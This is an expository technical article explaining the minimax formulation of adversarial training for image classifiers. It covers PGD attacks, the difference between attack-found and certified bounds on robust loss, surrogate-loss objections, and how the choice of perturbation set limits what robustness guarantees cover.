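# What the minimax formulation of adversarial training does and does not guarantee

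## The minimax objective and the algorithm that approximates it

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models, especially image classifiers, withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs. An attack changes each training input, within fixed limits, to raise the model's error, and the training procedure then adjusts the model on the changed inputs. The usual justification comes from robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics about decisions that must hold up in the worst case of some uncertainty. In these terms, the method is a minimax problem of choosing the model with the smallest worst-case error.

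### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list. The image is represented as a vector x, with one number for each color channel of each pixel. The output depends on x and on the model's weights, which form a second, usually much longer vector θ. Training searches for good values of θ.

That search needs a measure of how wrong the model is on one example. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy loss L(θ, x, y), which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 90% and about 4.6 if it is 1%. The aim is a low average loss over the distribution D from which inputs and labels come. Nobody knows D, so training minimizes the average loss over a finite sample instead (Gambella, Ghaddar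 and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019, *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*). The standard method is stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of examples, computes how the batch's average loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

A low average loss does not limit the loss at inputs that lie very close to the data but hardly ever occur in it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known illustration. The image classifier GoogLeNet labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then added a faint pattern with a size of 0.007 per pixel, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The probability of "panda" fell from 0.577 to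 at most 0.007, so the loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96. An adversarial example is an input like this, changed within allowed limits so that the model gets it wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the number of input dimensions. If a linear model has score w·x and every coordinate of x shifts by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With n coordinates and an average absolute weight of m, this equals εmn, which grows with n even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% when each pixel could move by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

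Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel. Training on it also gives little protection against adversarial examples. A network trained on images with random noise of ±ε in each pixel still got 86.2% of the adversarial examples wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without it. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. This is why researchers focus on the worst allowed change rather than a typical one.

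### The objective, term by term

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in the form that became standard:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The innermost term of the objective, L(θ, x + δ, y), is the loss of a model with weights θ on the input x plus a change δ. The label y stays the same, on the assumption that the change is too small to alter what the image shows.

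S is the set of allowed changes δ to an input x. Adding each change to x gives the perturbation set. The most common choice of S is a box, in which each pixel value may increase or decrease by at most ε (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε).

A threat model states what the attacker may change, know and compute. S specifies only what the attacker may change, and the formula has no symbols for the other two. Because the maximum is over all of S, however hard the worst member is to find, the attacker in the formula effectively has full knowledge of the model and unlimited computing power.

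"Max over δ in S" is the inner maximization, which finds the allowed change to one input that gives the highest loss, with the weights fixed. E averages these maximum losses over inputs and labels from D, which gives the robust loss for those weights. "Min over θ" is the outer minimization, which adjusts the weights to make the robust loss as small as possible.

The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker sees the final weights before choosing δ separately for each input. If the order were reversed, the attacker would have to choose every δ first, and the defender could tune the weights to those choices. This can only help the defender, so a model that does well in the reversed game may do badly in the real one.

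### From Wald to neural networks

Guarding against the worst case by minimizing a maximum is a much older idea than neural networks. Abraham Wald brought it into statistics in a 1939 paper, according to the entry *Abraham Wald* (2008) in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, which adds that scholars disagree about how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gave the general definition. A statistician must choose a decision rule without knowing the true distribution F of the data. Each rule has a risk that depends on F, defined as its expected loss plus the cost of gathering data. A rule is a minimax solution if its highest risk over all possible F is no greater than that of any other rule.

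One of Wald's examples is a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting a few of them, without knowing the share of defective items. A minimax rule protects the buyer against the least favorable share. Wald thought this reasonable when the experimenter has no prior probabilities, and he showed that the problem can be read as a game in which one player wins what the other loses. Adversarial training differs from his formulation in two ways. It maximizes over changes to single inputs rather than over whole distributions, and the attacker in the formula above sees the weights, whereas each player in Wald's game chooses without knowing the other's choice.

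Robust optimization brought worst-case analysis to engineering and planning. Suppose a planner wants the cheapest plan x, with cost c·x, that meets a list of linear requirements Ax ≥ b, but knows only that the data (c, A, b) lie somewhere in a set U. The robust counterpart is to find the plan that meets the requirements for every member of U and has the lowest worst-case cost. In the late 1990s Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that if U has a computationally manageable description, the robust counterpart is equivalent to an explicit problem that a computer can solve efficiently, even when U has infinitely many members. The standard textbook, *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), covers a decade of such results.

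In linear regression, an explicit formula can replace the maximum. Suppose we choose coefficients β so that Xβ is close to y, but the table of measurements X may be off by any error matrix Δ of total size γ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The worst-case misfit is the largest value of ‖(X + Δ)β − y‖. The error can add at most γ‖β‖ to the ordinary misfit, and an error aligned with the existing residual adds exactly that much, so the maximum equals ‖Xβ − y‖ + γ‖β‖. Minimizing the worst case is therefore the same as ordinary fitting with a penalty on large coefficients. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) uses this link to introduce robust optimization to readers from deep learning.

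Goodfellow and colleagues had already remarked that adversarial training can be seen as minimizing a worst-case error, but they minimized an equal mix of the loss on clean inputs and the loss on changed ones. In November 2015, two groups started from the minimax problem itself. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) objected that the earlier methods were heuristics with no analysis showing that the resulting classifiers were robust. Their objective was the sum of the highest losses within a distance c of each training example. Shaham and colleagues arrived at nearly the same formula from robust optimization, with an uncertainty set around each training point.

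Neither group could compute the maximum, because a deep network's loss is a complicated function of the input with many local maxima. Shaham and colleagues called finding the exact worst change "intractable in general". Both groups instead used a linear approximation of the loss around the input and found the worst change for that approximation. The formula came from robust optimization, but the theorem that made it solvable for linear programs does not apply to deep networks.

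Mądry and colleagues credited the formulation to Wald and replaced the single step with a repeated search. They argued from experiments that this search comes close enough to the true maximum for practical purposes.

### One step of training

Their algorithm repeats four operations many thousands of times.

1. Draw a batch of inputs x with their labels y from the training set.
2. For each input, pick a random starting point x₀ in its perturbation set.
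3. Hold the weights fixed and repeat k times: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and put back any pixel that has left the perturbation set.
4. Hold the changed inputs fixed and take one ordinary gradient step on the weights, lowering the average loss at the points just found.

Operations 2 and 3 are projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard inner attack, meaning the algorithm that training actually runs in place of the inner maximization. One round of it is

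xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest point of the perturbation set. For a box, projecting just means clipping each pixel to the range from x − ε to x + ε. (The word "descent" is there because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to ε = 8 and ran k = 7 steps of size α = 2. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel with the value 100 can then end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103 and the loss rises with its value for three steps. The pixel moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient's sign then flips because other pixels have changed, the value drops to 106. Only the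 sign of the gradient counts, so each step has the same size whether the pixel affects the loss strongly or weakly. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran the attack once each time an input appeared in a batch, since the input would get a new random start on the next pass through the data.

Adversarial training resembles data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly shifted or cropped copies of each image. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that adversarial training replaces augmentation's average over random changes with a maximum.

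The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used for the panda, is the case k = 1. It starts at the input itself and takes one step of full length:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The step follows from a linear approximation of the loss. Near x, the loss is roughly L(θ, x, y) plus the sum over pixels of gradient times change. Within a box, that sum is largest when every pixel moves the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the perturbation set instead limits the Euclidean length of the change, the best step points along the gradient. If it limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only the pixel with the largest absolute gradient.

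For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is exact. Write the labels as y = +1 and y = −1 and the score as w·x + b, with the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). An allowed change can lower the quantity y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁ and no more, so the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Here training can minimize the true maximum without searching for it. In a deep network, the gradient at x may poorly predict the loss at the far corner of the box, so the algorithm takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

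Extra attack steps add computing time. Shaham and colleagues expected their one-step method to double the time of ordinary training, since each batch needs one pass through the network for the attack and another to update the weights. By the same count, k attack steps need k + 1 passes per batch, or eight with the CIFAR-10 settings and 41 with the MNIST settings.

### Robustness under attack and robustness by proof

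The attack loss is the average loss at the points an attack finds. These points all belong to the perturbation set, so the attack loss cannot exceed the robust loss on the same data. It can be lower by any amount, and the attack's output doesn't measure the gap.

Test results are one-sided in the same way. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the attacks someone has tried. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an untried attack could succeed where the others failed. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unchanged test images correctly. With ε = 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Only the search differed between these attacks, since the network and the perturbation set stayed the same. The true robust accuracy on those images is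 at most 45.8%, and these tests give no lower bound.

A lower bound on robustness requires a certificate, which is either a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the model's prediction on a given input or a proved upper bound on a worst-case loss. For the linear classifier above, a correct prediction is certified if y(w·x + b) is greater than ε‖w‖₁, because no allowed change can then flip the sign of the score. With ε = 0.1 and absolute weights that sum to 20, an attacker can shift the score by at most 2, so an image that scores 3 on the correct side is safe and one that scores 1 is not. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. For the linear classifier, it equals the upper bound from the attack, but for a deep network the two bounds can differ greatly.

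The formula contains an exact maximum, which the algorithm only approximates. If the robust loss were small enough, few inputs would have any allowed change that fools the model. But training reduces the attack loss, which is measured on a finite sample of data at the points that k gradient steps reached. Mądry and colleagues conceded that their search might have missed isolated points of much higher loss. When training ends, it is therefore still unknown how much of the formula's guarantee applies to the trained model, even if the training loss is low.

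## What a small worst-case loss would guarantee

According to Mądry and colleagues, a small robust loss guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the network, because the loss is then small at every point of the perturbation set. The argument does not depend on how an attacker searches, so it would also cover allowed attacks that nobody has invented yet. For cross-entropy, a short calculation shows how small the loss has to be.

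### From a loss to an error rate

The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.693), then p is above 1/2. No other class can have as much probability, so the prediction is correct.

Suppose the perturbation set of some input contains an adversarial example. For that example, a wrong class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2. The highest loss in the set is therefore also at least ln 2.

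Call the share of inputs with at least one adversarial example the robust error. (It includes inputs that the model already gets wrong, because "no change" is an allowed change.) Each of these inputs adds at least ln 2 to the sum of worst-case losses, and every other input adds at least zero. It follows that

robust error ≤ robust loss / ln 2

A robust loss of 0.1 means that attacks can succeed on at most 14.4% of inputs, and a robust loss of 0.01 means at most 1.4%. The formula gives no information when the loss is 0.693 or higher, because it then allows an error of 100%.

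Frank (2025) proves a more general version for two classes in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error count, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. If some classifier could in principle make no errors under attack, then any classifier's robust error is at most its robust surrogate loss divided by the surrogate's value at a score of zero, which is ln 2 for the logistic loss.

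The bound applies to the average loss, so it allows some failures unless that average is extremely small. Ruling out even one failure among 10,000 images requires an average below ln 2 / 10,000, or about 0.00007. A higher robust loss also need not mean more errors. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that a model that is wrong on one input and very confident on the rest can have a lower average loss than a model that is right on every input but with little confidence.

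### A solved problem can have a large value

The smallest robust loss that a given type of model can reach may be large. Mądry and colleagues stress this point and relate it to capacity, roughly the size of the network. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them. Separating the boxes then takes a more complicated boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent.

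In CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues trained two versions of the same network against PGD, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. The final training loss at the points PGD found was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.0218 for the wide one. If these numbers were robust losses, the bound would guarantee a robust error of at most 3.1% on the training images for the wide network, but it would not restrict the narrow network's error at all. On MNIST, small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

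More capacity does not help when the perturbation sets of two images with different labels overlap, because an attacker can turn both images into the same picture. The probabilities that a classifier gives to the two labels for that picture cannot sum to more than one. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that uses this limit to compute the smallest robust loss that any classifier could have on a given set of images from two classes. The algorithm links every such pair of images, then finds the probabilities with the lowest average loss that respect the limit for every linked pair.

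They ran it on 5,000 images from each of two classes, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. The smallest possible loss stayed at zero up to a limit of about 3 for MNIST and 4 for CIFAR-10. For Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the smallest possible loss was 0.401 at a limit of 5. Even a perfect solution would therefore guarantee only that the robust error is at most 58%. An adversarially trained network had a loss of 0.451 under attack, so the guarantee was weak even though training had come fairly close to solving the problem.

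When the smallest possible loss is not zero, a classifier can get close to it without getting close to the smallest possible robust error. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) give an extreme case in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Two equally common classes have exactly the same distribution over a ball, and the attacker can move any point of the ball to any other. The best possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by giving every input the same label. Another classifier has a score of +1/n at the center of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker can move every input to the center or away from it, whichever produces the wrong label, so the robust error is 100% for every n. Yet as n grows, the robust logistic loss falls toward ln 2, the smallest value possible here.

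The example does not contradict the bound, which guarantees nothing when the loss is ln 2. Frank and Niles-Weed show that every convex surrogate, including the logistic loss, fails on this distribution, while some non-convex losses never fail in this way. Frank considers such distributions atypical. If the data have a probability density, the logistic loss fails only when several essentially different classifiers achieve the lowest robust error.

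### Three losses in a fixed order

On any fixed set of data, three quantities always have the same order:

attack loss ≤ robust loss ≤ certified upper bound

The robust loss lies between the loss an attack finds and a certified upper bound. Researchers usually compute the upper bound from whole ranges of inputs instead of searching for single points. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, classify training methods by which of these two values they lower. Adversarial training lowers the attack loss, certified training lowers the upper bound, and the most successful recent certified methods lower a mixture of the two.

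If a certified upper bound on the robust loss is small, the robust loss must be small too, and the ln 2 formula then limits the error. A small attack loss does not show that the robust loss is small. Mądry and colleagues report an extreme case. When they trained the wide CIFAR-10 network against the single-step attack FGSM, its attack loss fell to 0.00557. A robust loss that low would mean an error below 1%. The network classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, but 0.0% under PGD with the same perturbation set.

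Minimizing the loss an attack finds can widen the gap between that loss and the true worst case. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) observes that a lower bound on the worst-case loss is furthest below the true value where it is least accurate, which could "lure and mislead an optimizer". Training may therefore settle on weights for which the attack fails to find high losses that exist. An upper bound is too high at weights where it is loose, so an optimizer tends to avoid them.

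A linear classifier with two input coordinates allows an exact comparison. Let the weights be w = (2, −1), with no constant term, and let the input x = (1, 0.5) have label y = +1. The margin y(w·x) is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is positive, so the prediction is correct. The absolute weights sum to 3, so changing each coordinate by up to ε can reduce the margin to as little as 1.5 − 3ε.

At ε = 0.3, the worst point is (0.7, 0.8), with a margin of 0.6. Every other allowed point has a larger margin, so the prediction is safe. At ε = 0.6, the worst point is (0.4, 1.1), with a margin of −0.3, and the attack succeeds. The prediction stops being safe at ε = 0.5, where the worst-case logistic loss is exactly ln 2.

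Now add a weak attack that moves only the first coordinate, and a crude upper bound. The crude bound relies on the fact that the score cannot shift by more than the Euclidean length of w times the Euclidean length of the change. This product is at most √5 × √2 × ε, or about 3.16ε, slightly more than the true 3ε. The losses for three values of ε are:

| ε | Loss under the weak attack | Exact worst-case loss | Crude upper bound | Does an adversarial example exist? |
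|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.46 | No |
| 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.70 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.91 | Yes |

At ε = 0.3 the crude bound is below 0.69, which proves that the prediction is safe. At ε = 0.48 the prediction is still safe, but the bound is too loose to prove it. At ε = 0.6 the weak attack finds no loss above 0.55, and anyone who relied on that attack would wrongly conclude that the model resists attack.

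For neural networks, researchers can make the same comparison only where an exact solver is feasible. *Certified Training* (2022) compares the exact worst case on 100 test images with the results of PGD and an upper bound from interval arithmetic. A hybrid of the two methods was generally closer to the exact value than either method alone. But the hybrid's estimate can be too high or too low, so it doesn't demonstrate a successful attack or prove an upper bound.

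### Cross-entropy as a stand-in for errors

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that replacing the error count with a surrogate loss "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". This objection would apply even if the inner maximization were exact.

Their argument depends on the difference between minimizing and maximizing an upper bound. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the error, if a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a correct one as 0. It makes sense for the defender to minimize this bound, because the error can never exceed it, but less sense for the attacker to maximize it, because it can rise while the error stays at 0.

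In a problem with ten classes, an attacker might be able to reach two points, A and B. At A, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and each of the other eight 0.10, so its prediction is correct even though the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. At B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, so its prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes the loss chooses A and misses the adversarial example at B.

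Robey and colleagues also construct a complete classifier in which this happens. Its three classes have scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the input (0, −1) belongs to the first class. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy moves it to (0, −0.2), where the attack fails because the correct class still has the highest probability, at 38% against 31% for each of the others. The attack would have succeeded at about (0.57, −0.43), where a wrong class leads the correct one by 45% to 40%, but the loss there is only 0.92, compared with 0.97 at (0, −0.2).

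These examples show that when an adversarial example exists, the point of highest cross-entropy is not always one. Even a perfect search for the highest loss could therefore overestimate a model's robust accuracy.

The ln 2 bound still holds. An adversarial example has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.693, so if the perturbation set contains one, the maximum loss over the set is also at least ln 2. This is why the highest losses in the two examples, 2.21 and 0.97, are both above the bound. A true maximum below ln 2 therefore proves that the set contains no adversarial example.

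A similar argument gives an upper threshold. With K classes, a correct prediction has a probability of at least 1/K, so its loss is at most ln K. If the highest loss is above ln K, the point where it occurs must be an adversarial example. If the highest loss is between ln 2 and ln K (0.69 and 2.30 for ten classes), an adversarial example may or may not exist. With two classes, the two thresholds are equal, which is why the linear classifier above had only one.

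"All guarantees" is therefore too strong as a description of the exact minimax problem. The objection still matters in practice, because trained networks often have losses under attack in the undecided range, as the narrow CIFAR-10 network does with its training loss of 1.11. Reducing an input's worst-case loss from 2 to 1 does not guarantee that the model classifies that input correctly.

Robey and colleagues propose giving the attacker and defender different objectives. The attacker maximizes the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This difference is positive when the model is wrong and negative when it is right, so if its exact maximum is positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. The defender then adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy at the point the attacker found. The game is no longer zero-sum,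 because one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the principle that the attacker should maximize a lower bound on the error and the defender should minimize an upper bound.

Their attack, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class, or nine per image for CIFAR-10, and keeps the result with the largest difference. Robey and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models then available. Accuracy under BETA was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, and BETA was about five times as fast. An existing attack that also targets one wrong class at a time did at least as well as BETA on all nine models, so the benefit is not unique to BETA.

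Robey and colleagues also used BETA for training. A network trained in the usual way with ten-step PGD reached 46.7% accuracy under PGD at its best point during training but had fallen to 39.9% by the end. With BETA, accuracy peaked at 45.7% and ended at 45.4%. BETA thus avoided the late decline, known as robust overfitting, but it did not improve on the best result of ordinary adversarial training and took considerably more computing time. They attribute the decline to the surrogate loss, but BETA also searches much more extensively for each image, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

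The proof behind the new objective assumes that the attacker finds the exact maximum. Like PGD, BETA is a gradient search and may not reach that maximum, so it can still miss adversarial examples.

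## The perturbation set: robustness only to what was written down

Even an exact solution of the minimax problem covers only the inputs in the perturbation set. Someone has to choose that set before training, and the formulation provides no way to check whether the choice was sensible. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set that captures which images look alike to a person. They adopted one from earlier work that limits how much each pixel can change, and left better measures of similarity to future research.

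A guarantee for one perturbation set also holds for every subset of it, because a maximum over fewer points cannot be higher. It does not extend to a larger set. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) calls an attacker "unforeseen" if the attacker's set is larger than the perturbation set used in training and contains it. The robust loss against such an attacker is at least as high as it is over the set used in training, and without further assumptions it could be higher by any amount.

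### Three kinds of ball

Most perturbation sets limit the size of the change δ, where δ lists the changes to all n pixel values. There are three common measures of size:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

A ball of radius ε contains every change whose norm is at most ε. The ℓ∞ ball is the box from the earlier sections.

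In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc that fills 79% of the ℓ∞ box with the same ε. In ten dimensions, it fills 0.25% of the box. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it fills a fraction smaller than 10^-4000. Nearly all of the box is far from its center in ℓ2 distance, and its corners are √3072 ≈ 55 times ε away.

Researchers therefore give each ball its own radius. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, used 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. With these radii, none of the balls contains another. Each change in this table is inside exactly one of them:

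| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ norm (limit 0.03) | ℓ2 norm (limit 0.5) | ℓ1 norm (limit 12) | Allowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values change by 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 92 | ℓ∞ only |
| One value changes by 0.1, the rest by 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 24.7 | ℓ2 only |
| Twelve values change by 1 (black to white) | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | ℓ1 only |

Robustness to one ball can even rule out robustness to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a simple artificial task with labels +1 and −1. One strong feature is also +1 or −1 and usually equals the label. Many weak features are each very noisy and only weakly correlated with the label.

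Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts every feature by 0.04 moves the sum by 400, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can move the sum by only 2, which barely changes accuracy. A shift of 0.04 cannot change the strong feature's sign, but the ℓ1 attacker can use its entire budget on that feature and turn +1 into −1.

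Tramèr and Boneh show that any classifier's error rate, averaged over these two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same label. They prove a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes and rotations. They note that the distributions they study are much simpler than real data, so the theorem shows that the conflict can occur but not that it must occur for photographs.

### Sets that leave out harmless changes

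People still recognize a picture after someone rotates or blurs it, even though these changes can be enormous when measured pixel by pixel. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) added noise, motion blur or extra color saturation to a photograph of a rose hip. Each version had an ℓ∞ distance of 240/255 from the original, 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and each still clearly showed a rose hip.

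An attacker can use perturbations outside the set. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and it classified 71.0% of test images correctly under such attacks. When the attacker could choose, for each image, either a change of that size or a rotation and shift of up to 30 degrees and 3 pixels, accuracy fell to 8.7%. For a similar MNIST network, it fell from 91.4% to 0.2%.

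### Sets that include changes of meaning

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is above 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly gray by setting every pixel to 0.5. Mądry and colleagues raised this problem with a result from Shaham and colleagues, who had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 under the single-step attack FGSM. A classifier must give the gray image one label, so with ten equally common digits its true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%, and the reported 70% was possible only because the attack was weak.

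Smaller boxes can also include changes of meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) edited MNIST digits to look like different digits while changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.4. They showed the results to 40 labelers and counted an edit as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new digit. An automated method succeeded on 37 of 100 images, and editing by hand succeeded on 44 of 50.

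They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on 63% of the automatically edited images and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The certificates correctly proved that the network's prediction would not change, but for many of these images it should have changed.

Adversarial training encourages this error, because the formula keeps the label y fixed over the whole perturbation set. On edits within ε = 0.3 that changed the label people gave, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 never did. The comparison uses only a few dozen images, but Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained with larger ε agreed with people less often.

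Changing the radius cannot solve both problems. Another change to the rose hip photograph, also at a distance of 240/255, turned it into a picture of a different class, so any box large enough to contain the blurred photograph also contains that picture.

A better measure of distance could help, but a perfect one is generally unattainable. Under a perfect distance, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone could then classify a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labeled example. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

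Muthukumar and colleagues propose an approximation that depends on both the image and the direction of the change. They measure how far a change moves an image toward training images of other classes, relative to an estimate of the distance at which the class would change. In their ImageNet experiments, this measure was low for large amounts of noise, blur and compression and high for changes of class. The resulting sets are convex, so PGD can project onto them. But the measure represents other classes only by their training images, so it may be inaccurate for changes of meaning that those images do not capture.

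### Just outside the training set

Early experiments showed that robustness can end abruptly. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ε = 0.3, was 89.3% accurate under their strongest attack of that size. Its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3, and Tramèr and colleagues describe its robustness at 0.4 as very low.

The network's first layer suggests a reason. It used only three of its 32 filters, and each of these rescaled the image and set everything below a threshold to zero. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. An attacker who can raise them by at most 0.3 may not get them over the threshold, but one with a slightly higher limit can.

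These filters also made the network look robust to ℓ2 changes. Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with PGD, even at a radius of 4.5. Maini and colleagues later trained the same architecture against ℓ∞ changes and tested it at an ℓ2 radius of 2. Accuracy was 68.8% under their PGD attack but 18.2% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels, not gradients. It was 13.6% when an image counted as correct only if every ℓ2 attack on it failed. According to Tramèr and Boneh, an ℓ2 attacker can push individual black pixels over the threshold, but PGD does not find these changes because the gradient below the threshold is zero.

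On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues trained networks against one ball at a time and tested each network against all three. In the table below, the last column counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. The bottom three rows are for networks trained against all three balls.

| Training | Unchanged images | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
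| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, highest loss | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, combined search | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The network trained against ℓ∞ changes was nearly as accurate under ℓ2 attacks as the network trained against ℓ2 changes, but it lost most of its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. Training against ℓ1 changes did not make a network robust even to ℓ1 changes, because the network resisted little besides the PGD attack used in training.

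### Training on several sets at once

The obvious remedy is to enlarge the perturbation set by taking the union of several norm balls. The minimax formula stays the same, but the inner maximization now covers every ball. Tramèr and Boneh ran a separate attack for each ball and trained on either the perturbed image with the highest loss or all the perturbed images. The computing time for both methods grows in proportion to the number of balls. Maini and colleagues instead combined the balls in a single search. At every step, their method tries one move for each norm, projects each result back into its own ball, and continues from the point with the highest loss.

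Compared with ℓ∞ training, the combined search raised accuracy under all attacks from 15.6% to 47.0%, while accuracy on unchanged images and under ℓ∞ attacks fell by about two to three percentage points. Tramèr and Boneh compared a single network trained against multiple attacks with the best result that separate networks would allow. With smaller radii on CIFAR-10, separate networks reached 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks. If the two defenses did not conflict, one network could reach 66.2% against both attacks, but their best reached 61.1%.

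A union of two perturbation sets still leaves out combinations, such as half the allowed pixel change together with half the allowed rotation. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker mix the two in this way, the accuracy of networks trained on both sets fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

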